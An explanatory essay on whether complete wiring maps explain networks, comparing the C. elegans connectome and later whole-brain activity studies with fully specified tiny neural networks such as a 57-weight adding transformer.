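# Whether complete mechanistic maps of tiny networks lead to understanding larger ones

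## What is a complete map of a network, and what should it explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, by recovering the procedure that the numbers inside them carry out. Researchers in the field most want to understand frontier models, the most capable large language models at a given time. Some instead work on toy networks, which are very small and trained on a simple task so that a person can examine every part, and hope that the lessons will carry over to larger ones. Neuroscience made a comparable start in 1986, when John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes it as the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal.

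A complete map of a network records every unit and every connection in it. We have such a map for the worm, which has 302 neurons, and for a small network that Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained to add two ten-digit numbers. The adder is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It has only 57 weights and gave the right sum on all 10,010 problems of a standard test. Anyone with those weights and the standard rules for running a transformer can run the adder, but the worm's wiring diagram leaves out too much for anyone to simulate the worm from it.

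### The worm's wiring diagram

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and passes them on. Sensory neurons respond to the surroundings, motor neurons drive muscles, and interneurons link other neurons together. Most connections between neurons are chemical synapses, where one cell releases a neurotransmitter, a substance that acts on the next cell. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to become active, and an inhibitory one makes it less so. Neurons can also be connected by gap junctions, which are channels that carry electrical current directly from one neuron to another. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers build it from electron microscope images of very thin slices of tissue.

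Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, revised White's diagram using the original images, the laboratory's handwritten notes and new reconstructions. Their version covers 279 neurons, leaving out 20 in the pharynx, which form a separate system, and three that make no synapses with other neurons. It records 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. They judged it about 90% complete, so even this animal's map is "complete" only in a loose sense.

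The images also have limits that more slicing would not remove. They show where a chemical synapse is and which way it points, but not whether it excites or inhibits. Varshney and colleagues counted every contact equally, whatever its apparent size. Neurons also affect one another through molecules that diffuse outside synapses, and the connectome does not include this extrasynaptic signalling.

### The transformer's weights

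The map of a transformer includes all such information. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's parts in a way that suits the adder well. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In a language model the tokens are words or fragments of words, and in the adder they are digits. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept for each position in the sequence. Every later part of the network reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. In the adder, the stream has five numbers at each position. Two identify the digit and three give its place.

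Attention heads move information between positions. For each position *i*, a head computes how much to attend to each position *j* up to *i*, as proportions *A*(*i*, *j*) that sum to one. It then adds to position *i* the sum over *j* of *A*(*i*, *j*) · *W* · *x*(*j*), where *x*(*j*) is the residual stream at position *j* and *W* is a fixed matrix of weights. Separate weights therefore determine where the head attends and what it copies. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by weights, applies a function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies by weights again. At the end, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

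The adder has one attention head and one MLP layer with two units. Papailiopoulos, who maintains AdderBoard, a public ranking of the smallest transformers that can add, says that attention lines up the matching digits, the MLP does the arithmetic on them, and writing the answer one digit at a time handles carrying. Zarechnev's inventory of the 57 weights is more specific. For instance, three weights place the ten digits along an arc of a circle, and thirteen determine which positions the head attends to.

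Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets. Activations are the values a network's units take while it processes a particular input. The adder uses the same weights for every sum, but its activations change with each digit.

Researchers rarely describe a larger network weight by weight. Instead, they look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular combination of values rather than the value of a single unit. A circuit is a set of units and connections that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation, such as the neurons that make the worm wriggle backward when its head is poked. To test whether a part matters, researchers use ablation, which means removing or neutralising the part and seeing what changes. For example,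 they might kill a neuron in the worm with a laser or set a weight in a transformer to zero.

Superposition, the storage of more features or circuits than a network has dimensions, makes all of this harder because the features or circuits overlap and interfere. A residual stream 256 numbers wide has room for only 256 directions at right angles to one another, so a network with more to represent must use some directions that overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer language model with a stream of that width and found this interference in its weights. When the current token is the fragment "IN", the strongest direct push on the next token is towards "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh that push, but a reader going through the map's connections from largest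 to smallest would mistake this one for something important.

### Four meanings of understanding

People who say they understand a network may mean that they can predict its output, simulate it, explain compactly why it behaves as it does, or change it and know beforehand what the change will do. Someone can often do one of these without being able to do the others. A person with a pocket calculator can predict the adder's answers without looking at its weights. Someone who finds that killing a neuron stops a worm from backing away from a touch can produce the same effect in the next worm without knowing how the neuron contributed.

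Published definitions differ in which of these they require. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as closer control. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* emphasises the compact account, defining a good explanation as one that answers a "why" question and compresses many observations by exploiting their regularities.

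Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, argue that simulation is not enough to understand a brain. If neuroscientists had a model detailed down to the ion channels, but could predict behaviour only by running it, Gao and Ganguli would be reluctant to call that understanding. They prefer a test they credit to the physicist Richard Feynman: we understand a theory if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Engineers, for example, can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow before they compute the flow.

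A network with ten weights is enough to show the difference. It comes from *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released as test cases for interpretability. The network is recurrent, not a transformer, so it reads its inputs one at a time and keeps a small memory between them. It receives a number *a* and then a number *b*, and has to point to the second-largest, which is the smaller when there are only two. It has two units, and ARC's researchers set all ten weights by hand to +1 or −1.

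When the network receives 3 and then 5, its two units hold 3 and 0 after the first number, and 2 and 0 after the second. It then scores the two positions 2 and −2, so it correctly picks the first. Anyone with the ten weights can repeat this calculation for a million pairs, reproduce every intermediate value exactly and find no mistake. This simulates the network perfectly, but it doesn't explain why there are no mistakes or guarantee that the network will get the next pair right.

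Algebra explains why the network points to the smaller number. Each unit keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. After the network reads *a*, the first unit holds *a* if *a* is positive, and the second holds −*a* if *a* is negative, so the first minus the second always equals *a*. When the network reads *b*, the weights send *b* − *a* to the first unit and *a* − *b* to the second, and the unit that receives the negative value is set to zero. The output weights then take the difference between the units, which makes the score for the first position *b* − *a* and the score for the second *a* − *b*. The first position therefore scores higher exactly when *a* is the smaller number. This holds for every pair of unequal numbers, including untested ones. The algebra also shows how to change the network's behavior, since reversing the signs of the four output weights will make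 it point to the larger number.

The adder is only a few times bigger, but a compact account of it is already harder to find. Zarechnev gives two incompatible descriptions of how it carries. In the introduction to *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev writes that a one-layer network has to work out its carries by looking ahead at the input digits, because it cannot pass them along through the digits it has already written. Later, Zarechnev writes that the 57-weight version does pass them along this way. Every weight in that network is public, but a correct answer from it does not show which description is right.

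People who disagree about the worm's connectome sometimes seem to mean different things by "explain". Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon, who held that the connectome by itself "has not explained anything", since nobody had a comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, answered that much of what she and others knew about its rapid behaviours came through the connectome, which they consulted for hypotheses before every experiment. Both could be right, because Movshon was asking for a full account and Bargmann was describing a research tool.

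### Two separate questions

Does a complete map explain the network that it maps? And does explaining a small network help to explain a large one?

Gao and Ganguli explored the first of these with a thought experiment. They supposed that neuroscientists could measure all the connections, activity and learning in a circuit while the animal behaves, and asked how anyone would extract understanding from the data. They pointed out that researchers were already in that position with artificial networks. The connections, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the entire training history were all recorded, yet in 2015 the field still lacked a meaningful understanding of how these networks worked. The two cases belong together because when the worm's map fails to explain the worm, missing measurements may be the reason, but they can't be the reason for a transformer, where all of these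 things can be recorded.

There are two arguments that studying small networks will help researchers understand larger ones. The first is that the findings themselves carry over. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP layers, because they wanted to find simple patterns that they could then look for in bigger models. The second is that researchers need to build skill. ARC argues that to fully understand models with billions of parameters, researchers probably first have to find it easy to understand models with a few hundred. This could be true even if no mechanism in a toy network ever reappeared in a large one.

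Answering either question leaves the other open. Someone might explain every weight in a toy network and find that larger networks do the same job in another way. The adder gives some reason to take this seriously. When Zarechnev cut it from 67 weights to 57 by using one block of weights for three purposes, training arrived at what *MicroAdder* describes as a qualitatively different solution to the same task. If removing ten weights can change the solution, we can't assume that a mechanism will survive a change of many orders of magnitude in network size.

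A network that is only partly explained may still yield knowledge that applies elsewhere. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, reports that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour remain incompletely described and that the functions of many neurons are still unknown. Yet the worm researcher Oliver Hobert told Scientific American that the wiring had revealed logical principles common to much of biology.

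### How large the networks are

Among the complete maps of adult animals, the fruit fly's is the next in size after the worm's. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped a female's brain. Their connectome includes 54.5 million synapses between reconstructed neurons, out of about 130 million in the whole brain. A newer map covers a male's brain and nerve cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) gives its exact neuron count, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, give its synapse count and call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.

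| Network | Neurons | Synapses or parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding transformer | – | 57 parameters | Zarechnev |
| Worm | 302 | 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions | Varshney and colleagues |
| Small language model | – | 2.9 million parameters | Turner, Wu and Batson |
| Female fly, brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million synapses | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 125 million synapses | *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*; Januszewski and Jain |
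| Large language model | – | several billion parameters or more | ARC |
| Human brain | 86 billion | – | Januszewski and Jain |

A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, but the resemblance is loose. A synapse is a physical contact, and the map may not record its strength. A parameter is only a strength, and the adder uses some of its 57 parameters in several places at once.

The female fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, and the human brain has roughly 500,000 times as many as the male fly's brain and nerve cord. The gaps between artificial networks are similar in size. Turner, Wu and Batson's model is about 50,000 times the size of the adder, and a model with two billion parameters, which is small for a large language model, would be about 700 times the size of theirs. The largest network in ARC's collection that its researchers believe they more or less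 fully understand has 32 parameters.

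## What did the worm's wiring diagram explain, and what did it omit?

Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, England, picked the worm in the 1960s because it was small enough to map completely. He wanted to know how genes build a nervous system and how that system produces behaviour. His group planned to find worms that behaved abnormally and look for changes in their wiring, so it first needed a diagram of the normal wiring. Emmons recounts that Brenner passed over the fruit fly as too complex and tried various tiny animals. *C. elegans* nearly failed the trial too, because the first specimen, a larva in a hardy survival form with an impenetrable skin, gave poor images.

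### Making the map

Nichol Thomson, the group's electron microscopist, cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick. John White, who joined in 1969, built a computer system to trace the neurons through the images, but the machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory and never worked well enough. White and a technician, Eileen Southgate, did most of the tracing by hand, on about 8,000 photographic prints. They labelled each nerve fibre and copied the label from print to print until the fibre led back to a cell body. Then they followed every fibre again and listed its synapses. Because each synapse joins two neurons, it should appear in two lists, and they rechecked any that appeared in only one.

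After 15 years of work, White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) reported about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. Emmons reports that later researchers found only one tracing error when they made the neurons of living worms glow with a fluorescent protein.

White and colleagues made the wiring diagram by splicing together series of slices from several worms, one of them a male, so no individual worm had exactly this nervous system. They used a further series to check the most tangled region. The diagram lacked detailed connections for 58 motor neurons, and Varshney and colleagues had to add or update more than 3,000 contacts.

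Cook and colleagues published new maps of both males and hermaphrodites in 2019. Hermaphrodites, which make both eggs and sperm, are the sex with 302 neurons. In The Scientist's *Biologists Create New Maps of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons*, Emmons, who worked on these maps, describes what came before as "fragments of the worm's wiring". *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* counts 3,565 chemical synaptic connections between neurons in Cook's hermaphrodite map, against 2,194 in Varshney's older map of nearly the same set of neurons. If the newer map is right, models built on the older one lacked more than a third of these connections.

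Wiring also changes as a worm grows. Witvliet and colleagues (2021) mapped the main mass of nerve fibres in the head, the closest thing the worm has to a brain, in eight hermaphrodites of different ages. *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes* notes that the eight worms were genetically identical. *Edge-colored directed subgraph enumeration on the connectome* lists 775 connections in the newly hatched worm, and 2,193 and 2,189 in the two adults.

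### The touch circuit

A worm backs away when stroked gently on the head and moves forward when stroked on the tail. Explaining this reflex was the wiring diagram's clearest success. *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues, 1985) traced the reflex to six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons.

In the electron micrographs, a few neurons looked like touch receptors because they ran just beneath the skin and contained unusually large microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside a cell. The diagram showed that the ones in the tail fed into the circuit for moving forward and the ones in the head into the circuit for moving backward. It also showed which interneurons lay between the receptors and the motor neurons. To test these candidates, Chalfie and colleagues used a laser to kill the cells that would have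 developed into particular neurons, then watched how the worms behaved. Worms without the suspected receptors did not respond to a stroke from an eyebrow hair.

The diagram narrowed the search, but researchers could not have identified the circuit without the laser. In 2013 Bargmann and Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the stomach rhythms of crabs, pointed out that the number of synapses in a connection is a poor guide to its importance. The touch receptors in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes is essential for the reflex, and it is connected to the receptors by two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. In the head, the link that matters consists of two gap junctions out of 58 synapses. Someone who assumed that the connections with the most synapses carried the signal would have chosen the wrong neurons. Bargmann and Marder write that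 early guesses about how information flows through the diagram were mostly wrong.

Other researchers used the same method to study feeding, egg-laying and the chemical senses. By 2013 they had found that more than 60% of the worm's neuron types had a role in at least one behaviour, but they still didn't know what most of the connections did. Killing a neuron shows that a behaviour depends on it. This explains much of a reflex that runs from skin to muscle in a few steps, but much less of what a neuron does when it takes part in many behaviours at once.

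Most of the worm's neurons are of that kind. The neurons that control the choice between feeding, fleeing and searching for a mate are mainly in the head, where Emmons writes that no clear circuits were apparent. They are so heavily interconnected that a signal could get from almost any one to almost any other in a few steps. The behaviour is also harder to define. A worm looking for food moves in runs broken by turns, and it turns less often when conditions are improving. The timing of each turn appears to be random, so a good explanation would have to account for the probability of turning.

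### What the diagram leaves out

The wiring diagram's most basic omission is whether each chemical synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. Even if each of the 279 neurons in Varshney's map either excited all of its targets or inhibited all of them, 2²⁷⁹ possible networks, or about 10⁸⁴, would share the same diagram. Researchers can rule out most of these by identifying the neurotransmitter each neuron makes, and Varshney and colleagues used such data to make what they called a rough guess at which synapses excite and which inhibit. It remains a guess because the effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors.

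The strength of a synapse is uncertain too. Modellers usually use the number of contacts between two neurons as the strength of their connection. The 2019 maps include the sizes of the synapses, but *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* does not use them because it is unclear how size affects the signal. The touch circuit also gives a reason to distrust the counts.

The wiring diagram also omitted signalling outside synapses. Brenner liked to say that a complete map would let one answer a sceptic who suspected another wire: "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!" White and colleagues were more careful, warning in 1986 that some peptides (short chains of amino acids) seemed to carry signals over a considerable distance, and that electron micrographs would not show these connections.

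Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) published a draft map of this signalling in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. They started from laboratory tests of more than 55,000 combinations of neuropeptide and receptor, and kept 92 pairs in which the receptor responded to a low concentration of the neuropeptide. They then used data on gene activity to identify which neurons make each neuropeptide and which make its receptor. They counted two neurons as connected if the first makes a neuropeptide that the second can detect and the two are close enough for the neuropeptide to travel between them.

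Even if neuropeptides can travel only between neurons with fibres in the same bundle, they form 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for synapses. For 302 neurons, that is roughly 31,000 connections against 2,300. The two networks overlap little, with only 1,522 pairs of neurons linked by both neuropeptides and chemical synapses. The two CAN neurons, which are among the three that Varshney and colleagues left out, have strong neuropeptide connections in both directions with the rest of the nervous system.

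These are possible routes, and the map doesn't show when a neuron releases a neuropeptide or what the receiving neuron then does. Some are in use. The Transmitter's *Plugging invisible gaps in the synaptic connectome* describes experiments in which researchers activated head neurons one at a time and found signals that most likely travelled by neuropeptide. Such routes are hard to study individually. In the same article, Larry Zweifel, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, says that removing a single neuropeptide from an animal might result in "literally nothing", because others do the same job.

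Monoamines, signalling molecules such as serotonin and dopamine, form another layer. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) found that the monoamine network is star-shaped, with a few hub neurons broadcasting to many others. It has about as many connections as the synaptic network, so its influence comes from the reach of its hubs, each of which can alter a large part of the nervous system at once.

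### One diagram, many possible circuits

Bargmann and Marder argued that inspecting the anatomy fails to show what a network does, because each wiring diagram contains many possible circuits and does not determine which of them is active.

One example is a pair of sensory neurons called ADL, which detect a pheromone released by other worms. ADL's chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its gap junctions lead to a hub neuron, RMG, that encourages worms to gather. A neuropeptide receptor called NPR-1 can suppress RMG, which shuts down the gathering circuit but leaves the chemical synapses working. The response therefore depends on the worm's internal state, and even a perfect diagram of ADL's connections would not be enough to predict whether the worm will approach or retreat.

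The best evidence for the argument comes from the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 27 neurons that moves the stomach in two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm runs continuously, while the gastric mill rhythm, which works a set of internal teeth, comes and goes. Researchers worked out the connections decades ago by recording from the neurons, so they know which synapses inhibit, and they can watch the circuit run. Yet they cannot divide the diagram neatly into one circuit for each rhythm, because many neurons switch between the two. Every neuron and synapse in the ganglion is also subject to neuromodulators, substances that change how it behaves. These can silence a connection that is present in the anatomy or bring it back.

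Wiring alone is not enough to predict the behavior of even two neurons. Marder and two colleagues took a pair of cells from the ganglion that normally have no synapses with each other and used a computer to create artificial ones, so that each cell inhibited the other. The cells began to fire in alternation. Without changing the wiring, the experimenters could then greatly change the speed of the rhythm by adjusting either the strength of the artificial synapses or the size of one electrical current within the cells.

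Conversely, different settings can produce the same rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified pyloric circuit of three cells, trying more than 20 million combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties. About 450,000 combinations, or 2%, gave a rhythm within the range recorded from living animals. Some of these had widely different settings but almost indistinguishable activity.

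One way to fill in the worm's missing values is to look for ones that make a model behave correctly. If the worm is like the crab, many sets of values will work, and the behaviour alone won't show which set the animal uses. Varshney and colleagues cite a figure of more than 75% for the reproducibility of connections from worm to worm, so a substantial minority could differ. Two healthy worms might also produce the same behaviour with different synapse strengths, in which case a model assembled from several animals could combine values that never occur together in one.

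### Attempts to simulate the worm

People who tried to simulate the worm faced all of these problems. Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös (a physicist, not the mathematician) published a model of its crawling in 1991. They calculated the forces on the body, including internal pressure and friction with the ground, and assumed that stretch-sensitive receptors control the timing of the muscles. The simulated worm crept forward, but the model covered only locomotion, not the whole nervous system. According to a 2025 history in Asterisk magazine, teams in Oregon and Japan announced more ambitious plans in the late 1990s, but neither project really got started.

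A group at Hiroshima University got further in 2004 by simulating the circuits that control movement. They knew the wiring but not the electrical properties of the neurons and connections, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm respond to a poke on the head as a real one does. The simulated worm did little else. The simulation showed that the wiring was compatible with the reflex, which Chalfie had already established more directly with a laser.

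OpenWorm began on 1 January 2010, when Giovanni Idili, an engineer, announced on Twitter a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. He and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, then recruited a loose group of volunteers and academics. The project took its neural data largely from dead worms, so it had data on anatomy but not on activity. It simulates the body and the surrounding fluid with methods from computer graphics, and its *Master Reference List* includes the 1985 touch circuit among the findings for checking the model. According to an article in Asterisk, the project has made no substantial progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain in ten years, for lack of data. The article's writer is building a rival simulation and argues that newer microscopes now make the task possible, so has an interest in attributing the lack of progress to inadequate tools.

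In 2011, David Dalrymple, who was starting a project at MIT to measure living worms with light, expected to be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Dalrymple abandoned the project in 2012.

The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* announced a much more detailed model, BAAIWorm, in December 2024. Zhao, Ma and colleagues gave their simulated neurons realistic shapes and measured connections, and adjusted the network so that its overall activity resembled recordings from real worms. They joined this to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment, with signals passing both ways. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as a living one does. However, the model includes only 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total, according to a passage from their paper quoted by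 the Lifeboat Foundation. The team chose these neurons because earlier studies had linked them to sensing and movement.

In 2026 a group of fly researchers built a deliberately absurd model to show that realistic movement can be no evidence that a brain model is accurate. They fed signals from a simulated fly's body into a model of the worm's connectome, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the output into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, but all the learning took place in the added network, and the researchers noted that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome. BAAIWorm is far better grounded, since its brain and body belong to the same animal and its makers also compared its neural activity with recordings. A stricter test would be to remove a neuron from the model, or disturb it in some other way that nobody used to build it, and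 see whether a real worm changes in the same way.

### "Necessary, but not sufficient"

Few defenders of connectomes ever claimed that wiring was enough. Scientific American describes their common view as "A connectome is necessary, but not sufficient", and Varshney and colleagues called a connectome only "likely necessary". Hobert compares the connectome to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not where they are driving.

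The worm supports this reply in a practical sense. Chalfie told the magazine that without the diagram the group "simply would not have known which cells were connected to which". An experimenter without a map could have killed each of the 118 classes of neuron in turn, but testing every pair of classes would have taken nearly 7,000 experiments, and even then the results would not have revealed the order in which the signal passes through the cells. Crab researchers managed without electron microscopes by recording from neurons with electrodes, but the worm's neurons were too small for that at the time, so slicing and tracing was the only way to learn their connections.

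Some of the connectome's defenders still hesitated to say that everyone should map larger brains. Bargmann opposed a "Manhattan Project" to map them. Bargmann said the human genome project had made sense because biologists already knew how to sequence DNA, but said of connectomes, "We are not quite good enough at reading them."

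## What had to be added before wiring diagrams predicted brain activity?

For a long time nobody could compare the worm's wiring with the activity of its whole brain, because researchers recording many neurons at once could not reliably tell which was which. In 2021 a team led by the neuroscientist Eviatar Yemini solved this problem with a colour code for the worm's cell types. The first comparison found no correlation between the connectome and the recorded activity, and an independent team got the same result a year later, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. Some neuroscientists could not believe the result, while others found it no stranger than the difference between hardware and software.

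Both studies recorded spontaneous activity, which is a weak test. Neurons that happen to be silent provide no information, and two neurons that become active together may both be responding to a third. Activating one neuron and recording the others is a better test.

### Activating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under purple light and contain a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside an active cell. They held each worm still under a microscope, activated one neuron for up to half a second, recorded the others, and moved on to another neuron every 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

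A pair is functionally connected if activating the first neuron measurably changes the activity of the second, by whatever route. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, passed Randi and colleagues' test for this. Many of the rest were classed as neither connected nor non-connected, because the researchers required strong evidence for both. They had measured some pairs only once, and even in well-measured pairs the second neuron could respond on one occasion and not on the next, or respond in the opposite direction.

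Neurons joined by a synapse were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between two neurons grew. But a large fraction of the pairs joined by a synapse were not functionally connected.

An activated neuron can influence another through every chain of links between them, not just the single link that a synapse count describes. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network to find out what the connectome predicts. They took the connections and their strengths from the connectome, estimated from gene activity which synapses excite and which inhibit, and made standard assumptions about timing. Then they activated each simulated neuron and compared the simulated responses with the real ones.

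Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but the simulation failed to predict how strongly each neuron would respond. Randi and colleagues found that it scored below zero on R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time.

The guesses about signs and strengths may have been wrong even if the wiring was right. The sensory neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but a neuropeptide makes the overall effect excitatory. So the researchers fitted the signs and strengths to their measurements, allowing only connections present in the connectome. The match improved but was still poor.

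Randi and colleagues then looked for signals outside the synapses. Neurons store neuropeptides and monoamines in packets called dense-core vesicles, and worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* have trouble releasing these chemicals. The researchers repeated the experiment on 18 of these mutants. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected than in normal worms, and the connectome predicted the responses better, though still not well.

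The neuron RID is the clearest individual case. It has only a few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have almost no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses shrank or vanished in the mutants. All three also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. Elsewhere in the head, Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms and non-connected in the mutants. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as signals between other pairs, so neuropeptides can activate a neuron within about a second as well as slowly modulate its activity.

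Finally, the researchers tried to predict which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms. Synapse counts alone predicted this badly, the simulation did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best. The measured responses had an advantage because they already included the signs, strengths and delays that the researchers had to guess for the simulation, along with any signals that bypassed the synapses. They show how each neuron affects the others but don't explain the mechanism.

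The many genes added to these worms made them sluggish. When free to move, they crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Some of their signalling may also have been abnormal.

### Two networks with different shapes

A connectome might fail to predict individual responses but still predict the larger organisation. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, tested this on the same 188 head neurons. They built a synaptic network with 3,250 connections and a functional network with 1,151. They then used a statistical method to sort the neurons in each network into communities, groups with similar patterns of connection.

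The connectome split into 20 anatomical communities and the functional network into six functional ones. The members of most functional communities were scattered across many anatomical ones. The two networks therefore did not have the same organisation at different scales, which would have required each functional community to contain several whole anatomical ones. The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Of the 17 neurons in one functional community, 93% belonged to the anatomical community for the pharynx.

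The functional communities make biological sense, which is some evidence that their mismatch with the connectome isn't an artefact of noisy measurements. One community contains most of the neurons that detect smells and tastes and nearly all the interneurons for locomotion, a plausible grouping for an animal that steers by smell. In the connectome, these neurons fall into separate communities.

Dvali and colleagues also compared the hubs, the neurons with the most connections, in the worm's connectome and its signaling network. Few neurons were hubs in both. The Transmitter gives the example of AVEL and AVER, a pair involved in moving backward, which were. Researchers often treat a connectome's hubs as the influential neurons, which would usually have been a mistake in the worm.

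### Fitting a model to the wiring

A later result from the same Princeton laboratory seems to contradict all of this. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint posted in November 2024, Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used recordings from the 2023 experiment to fit a model that could use only the connections in the connectome. The model predicted responses in worms that were not used to fit it.

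The model is a linear dynamical system. In outline, it computes the activity of all the neurons at the next moment as

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* · *x*(*t*) + input + noise,

where *x*(*t*) is the list of activities now and *A* is a table of connection strengths. The entry for the effect of one neuron on another must be zero unless the connectome has a synapse from the first to the second. The computer chooses the remaining entries, including their signs, to fit the recordings.

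Even when restricted this way, the model can produce responses between neurons that share no synapse. Suppose neuron P excites Q with strength 0.5 and Q excites R with strength 0.4. Activating P by 1 raises Q by 0.5 at the next step and R by 0.2 at the step after. If P also inhibits R directly with strength 0.2, R first falls by 0.2 and then rises by 0.2. Its average response is then zero, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would class P and R as unconnected despite the synapse. Wiring alone can therefore produce both patterns that looked so odd in 2023, responses between neurons with no synapse between them and synapses that produce no average response.

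Creamer and colleagues tested the model by activating its neurons one at a time and comparing the results with recordings from the held-out worms. The model reached 92% of the highest score possible, which is limited by how consistently the responses repeat across worms. For example, if the responses of two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, a model at 92% of that ceiling would reach 0.46.

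The researchers also fitted models with the same number of connections but in shuffled places. These models did much worse, so the success came from the worm's particular wiring and not just from having few connections to fit. Allowing connections beyond those in the connectome did not improve the predictions.

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because the researchers fitted different things and scored them differently.

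| Model | Fitted to recordings | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randi and colleagues, simulation | No signs or strengths | R² for size of response, all pairs | Below 0 |
| Randi and colleagues, adjusted simulation | Signs and strengths | R² for size of response, all pairs | Better, still poor |
| Creamer and colleagues, real connectome | Signs and strengths in a linear model | Responses in held-out worms, relative to how well they reproduce | 92% |
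| Creamer and colleagues, shuffled connectome | Signs and strengths in a linear model | Responses in held-out worms, relative to how well they reproduce | Much lower |

The first row shows that anatomy plus reasonable guesses is not enough to predict brain activity. The third shows that the connections in the anatomy could, for the most part, carry the signals if given the right signs and strengths. The second row is harder to reconcile with the third, since both models had adjustable signs and strengths. Scoring probably explains part of the difference, because R² penalizes the model for all the variation between trials and worms, while the later score allows for it. Randi and colleagues also made simplifying assumptions to fit their simulation, which may have made it less accurate.

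Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", and Creamer added that for any individual connection, wireless signaling, such as by neuropeptides, "may be very important". Extra connections did not help, which partly supports Leifer's remark, but a fitted model can assign a signal to the wrong route. For example, the shortest paths from RID to the neurons it activates run through single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four worms' connectomes. A model that gave those synapses large strengths could reproduce RID's effects without any neuropeptides. Testing the model against *unc-31* mutants could expose this error, because their responses to RID are weak or absent and the model would predict a stronger response than the mutants show.

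Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, raised a related worry with The Transmitter, that researchers can't tell where the causality in the model comes from. Buelow suggested testing the model on a part of the nervous system where the pathways are fairly well understood, such as the senses.

Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, worked in the opposite direction, inferring connections from 21 recordings of worm brains. They used the connectome only afterwards, to check the results. Their method estimates how a small change in one neuron would alter another a moment later.

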